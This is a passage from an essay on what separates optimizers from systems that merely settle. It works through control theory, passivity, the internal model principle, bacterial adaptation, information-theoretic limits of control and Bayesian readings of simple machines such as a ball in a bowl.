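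A candle flame is also far from equilibrium. It releases about 70 watts, and part of that heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and turns to vapour. Hot gas rises and draws in air from below. The burning also produces the short-lived molecular fragments that keep the reaction going. If a gentle draught bends the flame, it straightens afterwards. The flame therefore maintains the conditions it needs to burn, runs on its own fuel and recovers from disturbances, but few people would call it an agent.

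One could accept the flame as a very simple agent, as some accept the ball as a very weak optimizer, but most writers add a condition that excludes it. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, who made the flame a standard example, calls it self-maintaining but not recursively self-maintaining, because it can't do anything different when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium swimming away from sugar can change direction. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, contrast organisms with simple structures such as vortices and convection cells. Organisms produce their own constituents and actively set themselves apart from their surroundings, for example with a membrane. The flame doesn't meet this standard because it has no membrane and makes neither wax nor wick, though it does make some of the fragments it consists of. Barandiaran and Rama acknowledge that the point is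 disputed.

Ball reports a further condition from the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, that an agent alters its environment in order to persist. The flame alters its surroundings in ways that help it burn, but applying the condition requires already knowing whether it does so in order to burn, which is the question the condition was supposed to settle. Ball himself points to the open-ended, improvised behaviour of organisms, which cyclones lack.

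These additions may well be right about organisms, but they are no longer about energy. Bickhard's bacterium differs from the flame because it responds to its circumstances, and it might spend no more energy swimming toward the sugar than away from it. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) departs further from the accounts based on self-maintenance and explains agency through hierarchical structure and control. *What is Agency?* (Virenque and Mossio, 2023) defends the view that agency rests on an organism's autonomy, but lists the step from agency to cognition as one of that view's open challenges.

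Self-maintenance is a poor test for optimizers because it excludes thermostats and comes close to including candle flames. A thermostat's target is a room at 20 degrees, and it does nothing to repair itself. The program that searches for √2 doesn't keep its computer running. Ball's survey describes robots as having pseudo-agency because their goals come from their designers, but that doesn't make a robot any worse at reaching its goal.

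## Is the difference that an optimizer cancels disturbances more fully?

Under a steady push, the ball settles to one side of the bottom and stays there while the push lasts. A driver in a steady crosswind steers the car back to the middle of its lane, even though the wind is still blowing. One might therefore say that an optimizer removes all or nearly all of a disturbance's effect, while a system that merely settles only limits it.

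### How much of a push remains

William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, measured how fully people cancel disturbances. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, starts from a loop in which a system senses some quantity and also acts on it. The input is what the system senses, such as the car's position in its lane, and the output is what it does, such as turning the wheel. Let U be the change in output per unit change in input, and V the change in input that one unit of output causes. Their product UV is the loop gain. If a disturbance alone would shift the input by h, the shift e that remains once everything has settled satisfies

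e = UV·e + h, and therefore e = h/(1 − UV).

A negative loop gain means the system opposes the disturbance. With a gain of −30, about 3 per cent (1/31) of the disturbance's effect remains.

In Powers' experiments, a practised subject used a control stick to try to keep a bar on a screen level with a row of dots. The bar's position was the sum of the stick's position and a slowly varying random disturbance generated by a computer. Subjects could see the bar but not the disturbance. In 60-second runs, they typically kept the bar's root-mean-square deviation within about 2 per cent of full scale. The stick moved opposite to the disturbance, and the correlation between the two was usually above 0.99 in magnitude. From simulations that fitted the data, Powers estimated typical minimum gains near −30.

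He then varied the task. Subjects did equally well when they chose another position for the bar, which Powers attributed to an internal reference signal. In another version, the computer distorted the stick's effect, so that the same movement shifted the bar up to three times as far near the edges of the screen as in the middle. Most subjects noticed nothing and kept the bar as steady as before, but the curve relating their movements to the disturbance changed to the inverse of the distortion. Powers warns that an experimenter could easily mistake such a curve for a law about the person, when it is a property of the apparatus.

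His algebra makes no assumption about what is inside the system, so it applies to a spring too. Suppose an object is held by a soft rubber mount with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, so that a push of 1 newton moves it 1 metre. A spring with a stiffness of 30 newtons per metre is then added. The spring's force is the output, so U is −30 newtons per metre, and V is 1 metre per newton. The loop gain is −30, and the same push moves the object only 3.2 centimetres. With a spring of 200 newtons per metre instead, the object moves half a centimetre. It hardly matters if the spring's force isn't quite proportional to its extension, because a stiff spring's settled force is still nearly equal and opposite to the push.

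If anything, high gains are easier for springs than for controllers that respond late. Powers shows the problem for controllers in a step-by-step simulation. If the output jumps at each step to the value set by the current error, the loop settles only when the gain is between −1 and 1. With a gain of −30, the swings grow if the output moves more than 6.5 per cent of the way to that value at each step. A mass on an ideal spring with some friction settles however stiff the spring is.

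The correlations in Powers' data are more informative than the 3 per cent. Under a slowly varying push, a spring's displacement is proportional to the push, so the two correlate almost perfectly even if the displacement is tiny. In the experiments, the correlation between the bar's position and the disturbance was normally below 0.1. Random hand movements could explain part of this low correlation, but Powers also saw signs that the output depended on the accumulated error. The error left by such a controller depends on how fast the disturbance changes, and over a long run a fluctuating quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change. In a later mailing-list message, Powers (1992) put most measured gains well beyond −30 and those for visual tasks in the thousands. The visual systems seemed to accumulate error, with a steady-state gain too high to measure accurately.

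### Adding up the error

Engineers had known since the 1930s that feedback works differently when it also uses the integral of the error, which is the error accumulated over time. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) recounts that feedback alone needs a high gain to reduce the final error, while feedback with an added integral removes a constant error completely at a moderate gain.

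Take the motor that imitates a spring and a damper, and let it also push back in proportion to the accumulated displacement. The mass then obeys

m x'' + c x' + k x + q ∫x dt = d(t).

The constant q sets the strength of the new term. While the mass is to the right of its target, the integral grows, and so does the motor's leftward force. Under a constant push D, the mass can rest only where the integral has stopped changing, which is at x = 0. There the integral term alone balances the push, so q ∫x dt = D.

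The mass does come to rest if q is smaller than ck/m. A larger q makes the motor overcorrect, and the swings grow. With m = c = k = 1 and q = 0.5, in metres, kilograms and seconds, a sudden, sustained push of 1 newton moves the mass out by 0.88 metres after about 2.6 seconds. The mass then returns, and after 20 seconds it stays within 4 centimetres of the target. With only the spring and damper, it would settle a metre away. The equation is linear and stable, so the new system is also ISS, with the integral counted as part of the state.

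The integral completely cancels only constant pushes. If the push grows by 0.1 newtons per second, the integral must grow at a matching rate, which requires a lasting displacement of 0.1/q, or 20 centimetres.

### Net work on slow pushes

The integral term acts as negative friction when the mass oscillates. Suppose someone shakes the mass so that x = sin ωt. Its velocity is ω cos ωt and, apart from a constant, the integral of x is −(cos ωt)/ω. The motor's extra force is therefore (q/ω) cos ωt, which is q/ω² times the velocity. This force points in the direction of motion, so it adds energy, and it is larger relative to the velocity when the shaking is slower.

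Engineers write the ratio of force to velocity during steady shaking as a complex number, whose real part describes the force in step with the velocity. On average, only this part transfers energy. For the mass with the integral term, the ratio is

Z = c − q/ω² + i(mω − k/ω).

The ratio of velocity to force is 1/Z, and its real part is (c − q/ω²)/|Z|². This real part is negative whenever ω is below √(q/c), which is 0.71 radians per second for the numbers above, or one cycle in about 9 seconds. At 0.5 radians per second, an oscillating push with a peak of 1 newton draws an average of 0.15 watts out of the machine for as long as the push continues. The available storage is therefore infinite, and the system is not passive at its port, though it would be passive if the boundary included the motor's power supply.

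### Why a passive system has to give way

A linear passive system can match the integral controller only if it is immovable. Suppose a constant push of 1 newton begins to act on the system at rest. Let g(t) be the displacement after time t, and suppose g settles at a final value g_f. A constant push supplies energy equal to the push times the displacement.

For a linear passive system that starts at rest, the total energy supplied can never be negative. If a sequence of pushes extracted any energy, making each push ten times stronger would extract a hundred times as much, so the energy extracted could grow without limit, which passivity rules out. In particular, g(t) can never be negative.

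Now push with 1 newton until the system has settled, which supplies an energy of g_f. Then reduce the push to half a newton. Because the system is linear, taking away half a newton moves it back by ½g(t). At the moment when g(t) reaches its peak g_p, the system has moved back by ½g_p against a push of ½ newton, so it has returned ¼g_p. The total supplied is g_f − ¼g_p, and since this cannot be negative,

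g_f ≥ ¼ g_p.

Therefore, if a constant push moves a linear passive system at all, the system must stay displaced by at least a quarter of its peak displacement. The integral controller violates this, since its peak displacement is 0.88 metres and its final displacement is zero. When the push drops from 1 newton to 0.5, the motor is still exerting the 1 newton it had built up. It drives the mass 0.44 metres past the target against the hand, doing 0.22 joules of work.

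The inequality is useful because no measurement can show that a displacement is exactly zero, and real integrators leak. If the controller loses 1 per cent of its accumulated sum every second, the mass settles 2 centimetres from the target, as it would on a spring of stiffness 51. But it first moves out by nearly 0.9 metres, and a linear passive system that moved that far would have to stay at least 22 centimetres away. So a record of pushes and motion can sometimes rule out every arrangement of masses, linear springs and dampers, although it could not distinguish the simpler motor from a spring.

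A similar argument works for nonlinear systems with only one state of lowest energy. Suppose the system starts in that state, moves under a constant push, and comes to rest with its port back where it began. The push has then supplied no net energy, so the stored energy is no higher than at the start, and the system must be back in its lowest state. But if it could rest there under the push, it would never have moved. A steady push therefore shifts the resting place of a ball in any smooth bowl with a single lowest point. The argument doesn't cover a machine with a charged battery inside its boundary, because the machine doesn't start in its lowest state.

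### What passive devices cancel exactly

The result concerns displacement under a constant force. For other quantities, passive devices can cancel a disturbance exactly. A constant push keeps a mass on a level track moving despite friction, but if we attach a spring, the velocity returns to zero while the push continues. The spring is an integral controller for velocity because its force is proportional to displacement, which is the integral of velocity.

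Ferguson, Donaire and Middleton (2017) explain in *Integral control of port-Hamiltonian systems* that a designer can add integral control to the velocity at the port and keep the system passive. In mechanical systems, though, the position is often what matters, and the same method doesn't work for it. Their controller holds the position exactly under constant disturbances. For a mass on a spring, it amounts to an integral term with enough added friction to keep the system stable. The closed loop has a simple energy balance, but it pairs the push with the velocity plus a term from the controller. If the push is paired with the velocity alone, the machine does net work on slow pushes, as before.

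A passive device can even hold a mass in place against a push that oscillates at one known frequency. Engineers use such vibration absorbers on machinery that hums at a constant speed. Suppose a push of 1 newton oscillates at 10 radians per second and acts on a mass of 1 kilogram, with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and a damping coefficient of 1 newton-second per metre. The push matches the natural frequency, so the mass swings 10 centimetres to each side. Now hang a second mass of 0.1 kilograms from the first by a spring of 10 newtons per metre without friction. Let y be the displacement of the small mass. It obeys

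0.1 y'' = −10 (y − x).

By itself, the small mass also swings at 10 radians per second. Once the starting motion has died away, the large mass stands still, and the small one swings 10 centimetres to each side, exactly out of step with the push. Its spring exerts a force on the large mass that is always equal and opposite to the push. The push adds no energy, because the point where it acts doesn't move.

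At other frequencies the absorber doesn't fully cancel the push, and at some it makes the large mass swing further. At 8.5 radians per second, for example, the mass swings nearly 12 centimetres to each side, compared with 3.5 without the absorber. Friction in the small spring would also leave some motion at the intended frequency.

The absorber can hold the mass in position against an oscillating push because an oscillation with zero velocity amplitude also has zero displacement amplitude. Under a constant push, zero velocity only means that the mass has stopped, and it may have stopped anywhere. A passive device can bring the velocity to zero in both cases, but a constant push still leaves the mass displaced.

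### The internal model principle

The spring, the absorber and the integral controller all work because they respond to the error and contain a model of whatever generates the disturbances. In *The internal model principle of control theory*, Wonham and Francis (1976) proved that a linear controller must have both properties if it is to cancel a class of disturbances exactly and still do so when the properties of the controlled machine change slightly.

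A model, in this sense, is a part whose own motion follows the same equation as the disturbance. A constant push obeys d' = 0, and a push that oscillates at frequency ω obeys d'' = −ω²d. In the integral controller, the accumulated displacement w obeys w' = x, which becomes w' = 0 when the error x is zero. The small mass in the absorber obeys y'' = −100(y − x), which becomes y'' = −100y when x is zero, the same equation as a push that oscillates at 10 radians per second. Only x drives the small mass, so the absorber responds to the error, as the principle requires. It also keeps working if the large mass or its spring changes, as long as the small mass and its spring stay the same.

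| Device | Quantity it returns to zero | Push | Internal model | Passive at the port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper | Velocity | Constant | x' = v | Yes |
| Vibration absorber | Displacement | One frequency | y'' = −ω²(y − x) | Yes |
| Integral controller | Displacement | Constant | w' = x | No |

Wonham's 2018 paper gives an elementary version of the proof. A controller that responds only to the error runs by itself once the error is zero. It must still cancel the disturbance, so it has to generate a copy of the disturbance without any input. The proof also assumes that different states of the disturbance's source lead to different behaviour in the controller, which makes the copy complete.

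In the discussion below *The internal model principle a straightforward explanation*, a reader objects that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The reply largely agrees, but adds that, according to Wonham, working controllers naturally meet the assumptions. The objection is fair for this part of the theory, but it applies less to Wonham's second result, which derives the dependence on error from robustness. For example, a motor that always pushes back with 1 newton cancels a push of 1 newton without measuring anything, but it doesn't fully cancel a push of 1.1 newtons.

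Having an internal model doesn't seem to distinguish optimizers from passive systems, since the absorber's model is a small weight on a spring. Wonham thinks the internal model principle captures only a primitive kind of intelligence, and he leaves learning, adaptation and problem-solving as open questions.

### Le Chatelier's principle

According to Le Chatelier's principle in chemistry, when a change disturbs a system in stable equilibrium, the equilibrium shifts to offset part of the change. Suppose substances A and B turn into each other and are in balance when their amounts are equal. If someone adds 1 mole of A to a vessel containing 1 mole of each, half the addition turns into B, leaving 1.5 moles of each. The vessel still holds half a mole more A than before the addition. At equilibrium the mixture has its lowest free energy, which at constant temperature plays the part of stored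 energy. Converting all the added A would leave 1 mole of A and 2 moles of B, a mixture with higher free energy.

The offset applies to a single change such as this addition. If an outside influence keeps acting on a system at equilibrium, slow internal changes tend to increase its effect. For example, if two springs are joined end to end and one is stuck in thick honey, a steady push compresses the free spring at once and then slowly compresses the other, so the displacement keeps growing.

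### The energy cost of adaptation in bacteria

Some cells nevertheless offset lasting influences almost completely. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses receptors on its surface to find food. When the concentration of a nutrient suddenly rises, the receptors' activity drops in less than a second. It recovers over about a minute, although the concentration remains high, and the receptors can then detect the next change. Enzymes restore the activity by attaching small chemical groups, called methyl groups, to inactive receptors and removing them from active ones. The number of methyl groups rises as long as the activity is too low, so it records the accumulated error.

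Sontag points out that this differs from the usual engineering problem. A car's suspension should hardly let a bump through, whereas the bacterium needs a large first response to detect the change. He therefore proved a version of the internal model principle that assumes such a response instead of robustness.

In 2012, G. Lan and colleagues argued that accurate adaptation of this kind always requires energy. Their model has a single receptor that is either active or inactive and carries zero to four methyl groups. They proposed, based on approximate solutions, that the power consumed is proportional to the speed of adaptation and to the logarithm of its accuracy. At a given speed, each tenfold reduction in error would then require the same additional power. They also let bacteria run low on energy in a medium with few nutrients. The cells adapted more and more slowly but remained accurate,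 which matched the theory.

*Energy dissipation in an adaptive molecular circuit* (Wang, Lan and Tang, 2015; a different Lan) derives the model's steady state analytically. In the model, α measures the reverse rate of each tagging reaction relative to its forward rate. Without fuel, α is about 2.7, and adaptation occurs only when fuel lowers α below 1. If α is above 1, the activity drops when the nutrient arrives and then slowly drops further, like the two springs. So Lan and colleagues were right that this mechanism needs a supply of energy.

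But Wang and colleagues found no minimum power for a given accuracy. Their formulas give an energy use of about 6 kT per receptor every 200 seconds for α = 0.1, where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. That is roughly a third of the energy the cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its common fuel. The error is about 5 per cent if the receptor is in the middle of its range. With a range of eight methyl groups instead of four, the error falls to about 0.05 per cent at almost the same power, because the error depends on how often the receptor runs out of groups to add or remove and the power does not. With only four groups, extra power stops reducing the error at around 2 per cent.

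A receptor with more methyl groups can even use less energy. For α = 0.9, energy use falls to about 0.2 kT in the same time, but keeping the error at 5 per cent requires a range of nearly 60 groups. The receptor also responds more slowly, because the rate at which the methyl groups correct an error is proportional to 1 − α, which is nine times smaller than before. Wang and colleagues studied only steady states, so their result doesn't rule out a different law relating energy, accuracy and speed.

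Other mechanisms need no fuel. De Palo and Endres (2013), in *Unraveling Adaptation in Eukaryotic Pathways*, imagine a primitive cell whose membrane lets the nutrient seep in. Each receptor has an outer binding site that switches it off and an inner one that switches it on. When the concentration outside jumps, the receptor switches off, and as the concentration inside catches up, the two effects cancel exactly. The stimulus supplies the energy, and the dissipation stops when the concentrations are equal. In effect, the receptor responds to the concentration difference that drives the nutrient inward, which decays to zero like the velocity of a damped mass on a spring. De Palo and Endres think that spending energy on adaptation lets a cell adjust how strongly and how fast it responds.

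The review *Bacterial chemotaxis* (2015) also gives speed, accuracy and lower noise as reasons why cells burn fuel to adapt when designs that use less energy seem possible. Sartori and Tu explain the last of these in *The free energy cost of reducing noise while maintaining a high sensitivity*. A system in equilibrium cannot be both very responsive and very steady. A soft spring, for example, moves further than a stiff one when pushed, but thermal motion also shakes it more. A system that consumes energy can avoid this compromise. Most of the energy goes into staying ready to respond. According to *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation*, responding to a sudden change in concentration takes only about a tenth of the energy the cell uses to run the sensing system in the meantime.

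More recent studies examine limited or incomplete adaptation. Kharbanda and Sabass (2024), in *Sensory adaptation in a continuum model of bacterial chemotaxis*, study how a finite range of internal states limits the stimuli a cell can adapt to. *Multiple Pareto-optimal solutions of the dissipation-adaptation trade-off* (2024) finds that a model of a cellular thermostat has more than one best compromise between energy use and error. *Local imperfect feedback control in non-equilibrium biophysical systems enabled by thermodynamic constraints* (2025) connects imperfect feedback with the laws of thermodynamics.

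Real bacteria also adapt imperfectly. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) found in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* that *E. coli* adapts less precisely as the concentration of the attractant rises. If only exact cancellation made something an optimizer, the same bacterium might qualify at low concentrations and fail at high ones, although it uses the same receptors and enzymes at both.

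## Is the difference that an optimizer uses information?

One could distinguish an optimizer from a system that merely settles by saying that the optimizer gathers information about its situation and uses it to reach the target, while the other system gets there without any. Even a bacterium that adapts imprecisely senses how much food surrounds it and acts on that information. A thermostat measures the temperature before it switches the heater on, but a ball in a bowl falls without measuring anything.

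### What a bit of information can buy

To test this, we need a measure of how much a controller achieves and a measure of how much it knows. Entropy supplies both. It expresses how widely a system is spread over its possible states. If each state x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A system that is certain to be in one state has zero entropy, a fair coin has 1 bit, and a system with eight equally likely states has 3 bits. Control lowers entropy by taking a system that could be in many states and leaving it in one of a few.

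Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much of this reduction requires information. In open-loop control, the controller picks its action without regard to the system's state, as a hand brake does. In closed-loop control, or feedback, it first observes the state. The information it gathers is the mutual information I(X;C), the number of bits by which knowing the controller's state C reduces the uncertainty about the system's state X. Their theorem reads

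ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction with feedback and ΔH_open is the best reduction without it. Each bit gathered improves on open-loop control by at most one bit.

Suppose a coin lies under a cup, heads or tails with equal probability, and the controller can only turn it over or leave it alone. Neither action lowers the entropy if the controller doesn't look. If it looks, it can make the coin show heads every time, so it gathers 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. If it misreads the coin one time in ten, it gathers only 0.53 bits, and 0.47 bits of entropy remain.

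A longer paper from 2004, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, makes clear that the open-loop term has to be the largest entropy reduction that a single action can achieve from any starting distribution, not only the actual one. For example, a marble is equally likely to be in any of four trays. Lever A moves it to tray 1 if it is in tray 2. Lever B moves it from tray 3 or 4 to tray 1, from tray 1 to tray 3, and from tray 2 to tray 4. Pulling either lever blindly lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that knows whether the marble is in the first two trays or the last two has 1 bit of information and can always get it into tray 1, a reduction of 2 bits. That is more than 0.5 + 1, but the theorem still holds because lever A removes a full bit when the marble is equally likely to be in tray 1 or tray 2, which makes the open-loop term 1 bit and the limit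 2 bits.

### Converging without looking

The open-loop term can be large. Suppose the ball in honey from the first section starts anywhere within 30 centimetres of the bottom. After ten seconds its distance from the bottom has shrunk by a factor of 148, so it lies somewhere in a 4-millimetre stretch instead of a 60-centimetre one. Its entropy, counted over small cells of equal width, has fallen by 7.2 bits without any measurement. Touchette and Lloyd call such dynamics dissipative because they squeeze many states into fewer, and they note that a controller with dissipative actions available would need no information. Convergence is therefore no evidence that a system uses information, however wide the basin and however small the target.

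By contrast, a motor that can only shift a mass along a frictionless track has an open-loop term of zero, because shifting every possible position by the same distance leaves the spread unchanged. To match the honey in a single move, the motor needs a sensor that reports which of 148 intervals, each 4 millimetres wide, contains the mass. The motor then shifts the mass by the distance from the middle of that interval to the target. The sensor's report carries 7.2 bits, exactly the minimum needed.

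The motor also has to use the information well. If the sensor's random error is as large as the initial spread of the mass, the reading carries half a bit of information, but a motor that corrects by the full reading leaves the spread as wide as before. Touchette and Lloyd show that a smaller correction can use all of the information. In this case, the motor should correct by half the reading.

So the bound separates the motor from the honey, at least while we list the motor's possible actions as simple shifts. But if we draw the boundary around the motor, sensor and mass together, we have a single machine that converges by its own dynamics, as the ball does. The same freedom to choose the boundary made it hard to say which system the battery belongs to.

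Unstable targets, which a system tends to leave, are better evidence. Touchette and Lloyd study the logistic map, x → r x(1 − x), a standard example of chaos. With r = 3.7825, x can stay at about 0.736 forever, but nearby values spread apart by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. A controller that slightly adjusts r can hold x in a small region around this value only if it measures x to within about two thirds of the region's width. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, a sensor that rounds its readings came close to this limit, while one with random errors did noticeably worse. But holding a system at an unstable target doesn't always require a sensor. A rigid pendulum will stand upright if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, even though the shaking doesn't depend on the pendulum's motion.

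### The kicks that come with friction

The equation used so far omits one effect of friction that limits how far the ball's entropy can fall. Friction comes from collisions with molecules, and the collisions that slow a moving ball also kick a resting one. In honey, the kicks increase the variance of the ball's position at a rate of 2k_BT/c, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The bowl and the friction together reduce the variance at a rate of 2k/c times its current value. The two balance when

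variance of position = k_BT/k.

The damping coefficient cancels because more friction means both stronger kicks and a slower return. The formula also holds for a ball with inertia.

In a bowl with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the resulting spread at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, is 20 picometres. That is a fraction of the width of an atom, so leaving it out did no harm. But for a stiffness of 1 micronewton per metre, which is typical for a microscopic bead held weakly by focused laser light, the spread is 64 nanometres. If a bead starts closer to the centre than that, the range of its likely positions will widen over time.

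No ISS estimate covers these kicks, because they have no maximum size in the usual model. A bead in an ideal trap will eventually wander arbitrarily far from the centre, although its probability density at ten times the typical distance is only e⁻⁵⁰ of the value at the centre.

### Colder than the surroundings

A machine can beat the limit of 64 nanometres by measuring the bead's velocity v and applying an extra force −gv. Physicists call this cold damping. The extra force acts as friction, but if the measurement is perfect it brings no kicks of its own. The variance falls to

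(k_BT/k) · c/(c + g).

With g = 99c, the bead moves as though its surroundings were at 3 kelvin instead of 300, and its spread shrinks to 6.4 nanometres.

Imperfect measurement limits how far feedback can cool a small particle levitated by light, because light that misses the detector carries away information that the controller could have used. *Quantum feedback cooling of a trapped nanoparticle by using a low-pass filter* (2025) explains that if the detector catches light with efficiency η, feedback based on its signal cannot cool the motion below an average of ½(1/√η − 1) phonons, where a phonon is the smallest step in the energy of the vibration. An efficiency of one half allows about 0.2 phonons, and getting below one phonon requires an efficiency above one ninth. Experimenters have got below one phonon with this kind of feedback.

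The second law of thermodynamics permits this cooling because gathering and erasing information requires work. Touchette and Lloyd show that each bit lets a feedback controller draw up to k_BT ln 2 of additional heat from its surroundings, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. If gathering and then erasing a bit required less work than that, an engine could run on the heat of a room at a single temperature, which the second law forbids.

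Suppose c/m is 1 per second in the example above. The extra damping then removes 143 bits of entropy per second, so the controller must gather at least that much new information, which requires at least 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. The feedback removes the heat that the bead draws from its surroundings, which is only 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ watts. Cooling the bead therefore takes at least a hundred times as much power as the feedback extracts in heat. *Thermodynamic approach to quantum cooling limit of continuous Gaussian feedback* (2025) derives a second law of this sort for quantum systems, in which the rate of information flow limits the temperature that feedback can reach.

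A cold damper can also reduce the spread below k_BT/k, so a spread that small isn't enough to identify information use. If we attach the bead to a second damper with coefficient 99c near absolute zero, it also settles at about 3 kelvin. Cooling the damper beforehand takes work, but no one has to observe the bead.

A recent experiment falls between the two cases. *Cooling of an optically levitated nanoparticle via measurement-free coherent feedback* (2025) reports a feedback loop that runs through an optical fibre, with no detector or electronics. The experimenters tuned the delay and phase of the light so that it opposed the particle's motion, which reduced the vibration to a few hundred phonons. For a particle that swings 100,000 times a second, room temperature corresponds to about 60 million phonons, and a few hundred phonons correspond to a few thousandths of a degree above absolute zero.

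Whether this loop uses information depends on the definition. The light in the fibre is correlated with the particle's motion, and I(X;C) measures only correlation. But honey molecules also leave each collision with velocities that depend on how the ball was moving, so if correlation with the surroundings were enough, the ball would use information too.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to separate the correlations that matter to a system from those that don't. They imagine scrambling the correlations between a system and its environment, and compare how well the system persists with and without them. Their usual measure of persistence, which they call viability, is the negative of the system's entropy, because a system whose probability is spread over too many states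 is unlikely to be in one of the few that keep it going.

Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many have crumbled a year later, so a rock's correlations with its field do almost nothing to keep it intact. Hurricanes persist equally well over any warm sea. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is likely to starve if someone moves it to another forest, because its memories of the hiding places won't help it find food there.

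Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply the definition to a simulated agent that starts in the middle of five locations in a row and knows which one contains food, which amounts to 2.32 bits. The agent can eat from its own location or an adjacent one, so it does not need to distinguish among the three middle locations. Only 1.37 bits affect its survival, and only these count as semantic information. Scrambling all 2.32 bits lowers the agent's viability by 22 bits, because a dead agent can be in far more states than a living one.

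The ball in honey resembles the rock when the test is applied to any initial correlation between the ball's state and the pushes to come. Scrambling that correlation makes almost no difference after ten seconds, because by then the influence of the starting position has shrunk 148-fold. The fading term in the ISS estimate guarantees a similar result for every ISS system.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider information that a system acquires over time. Suppose a constant push of 1 newton acts on the ball, to the left or to the right with equal probability. They mention a set of viable states as an alternative to entropy, so we count the ball as viable when it is within 5 centimetres of the bottom. The ball settles 10 centimetres to one side and is not viable. To scramble the flow of information, we make the ball respond to a push whose direction is redrawn at random every hundredth of a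 second. The pushes now nearly cancel, and the ball typically stays within about half a centimetre of the bottom. The information that the ball receives about the push therefore has negative value, as it does for an imaginary bacterium in the paper, which detects food and swims away from it. If we instead count the ball as viable when it is at rest, the value is positive, because the ball comes to rest under a constant push but keeps jittering under the scrambled pushes.

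If we scramble what passes from the mass to the controller, the motor responds to positions that the mass never had, and the mass drifts away. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest measuring this flow of information too, and give the example of a person whose artificial pancreas monitors their blood sugar. A rigid bowl has no changing state that could register the ball's position, so there is nothing to scramble. This is the clearest difference between the two machines in this test, but it depends on how finely we describe the passive one. The coils of a real spring stretch as the mass moves, and if we scrambled their stretching, the spring would also pull with the wrong force.

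### A governor that makes predictions

Some researchers doubt that there is a fact about which systems use information, since an observer can describe very simple machines as if they were drawing inferences. The usual test case is James Watt's governor for steam engines. Its two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outward as it speeds up, which partly closes the steam valve through a linkage. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the angle of the arms is related to the engine's speed but doesn't represent it. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) recounts the philosopher William Bechtel's reply that it does, because the valve uses the angle as an indicator of the speed. Van Gelder also pointed out that the angle and the speed don't match while the engine is changing speed. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) answers that this is only a delay, since the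 arms and the valve need time to move.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, rewrote the governor's equations as a process that reduces the error of its predictions about the engine. In their view, the model of the engine belongs to the observer's description and is not inside the governor, and a theory that can describe almost any system in this way explains little about minds. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) accepts that one can always model an object as if it were inferring its environment, and treats this as a useful feature of the mathematics.

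The ball in honey submits to the same treatment. Its equation, c x' = −kx + d, is equivalent to

(kx)' = (k/c)(d − kx).

If we read kx as an estimate of the push, the estimate moves toward the force d currently applied to the ball, at a rate proportional to the difference. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy readings, works the same way. Suppose d consists of a slowly drifting push plus rapid random noise. Once the initial uncertainty has settled, Bayes' rule gives the ball's equation if the push's typical drift over a time c/k (2 seconds for the ball in honey) equals the typical error that noise leaves in an average of d over that time. The ball is then an optimal Bayesian estimator of the push.

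In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) set out to formalize a condition that such a reading must satisfy. The observer assigns a belief to each state of the system. Whenever an input changes the state, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule derives from the old belief and the input. This condition rules out many readings. For example, it rules out one in which the push drifts faster than assumed above, because the ball would then be revising its estimate too slowly. But it allows the reading above, and one system can have many readings that satisfy it. It even allows a reading that assigns every state the same belief, that anything might be happening.

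*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that every internal model in the control engineer's sense also has a Bayesian reading. The beliefs in this reading are sets of possibilities without probabilities. For example, when a mass on a spring has come to rest under a constant push, its displacement x corresponds to the belief that the push is exactly kx. This belief stays fixed because the push is constant. The paper points out that readings of this kind essentially ignore the observations, which is surprising if one expects a Bayesian reading to show a system learning from its senses.

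Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem about regulators in general in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting states, the agent and its environment together stay forever in a set that an observer has labelled good. They show that any such agent can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, although the beliefs may be trivial. A ball at rest in an undisturbed bowl is a good regulator if we label that state good. Virgo and colleagues accept that the goal and the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, but hold that the patterns that make such an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

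The Bayesian reading therefore still applies to the ball even if we require consistency. We could also require that the supposed knowledge help the system reach its target. If the target is the bottom of the bowl, the ball's estimate of the push works against it, because the estimate is proportional to the ball's distance from the bottom. The more accurately the ball tracks a steady push, the further it is from the target. As with scrambling, the verdict changes if the target is only to be at rest.

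*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) proposes a different restriction. It accepts that the governor is a model of its environment from an observer's point of view, but reserves the claim that a system has a model for cases where the claim leads to new, testable predictions. The Kalman reading of the ball adds no predictions to those of the equation of motion. If someone slides the scale of the motor's sensor 5 centimetres to the right, the mass will settle 5 centimetres to the right of its old target, just as a mass on a spring does when someone moves the spring's anchor. We can predict the spring's behaviour without mentioning beliefs.

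## Must an optimizer have a separate correcting part and a target that can be reset?

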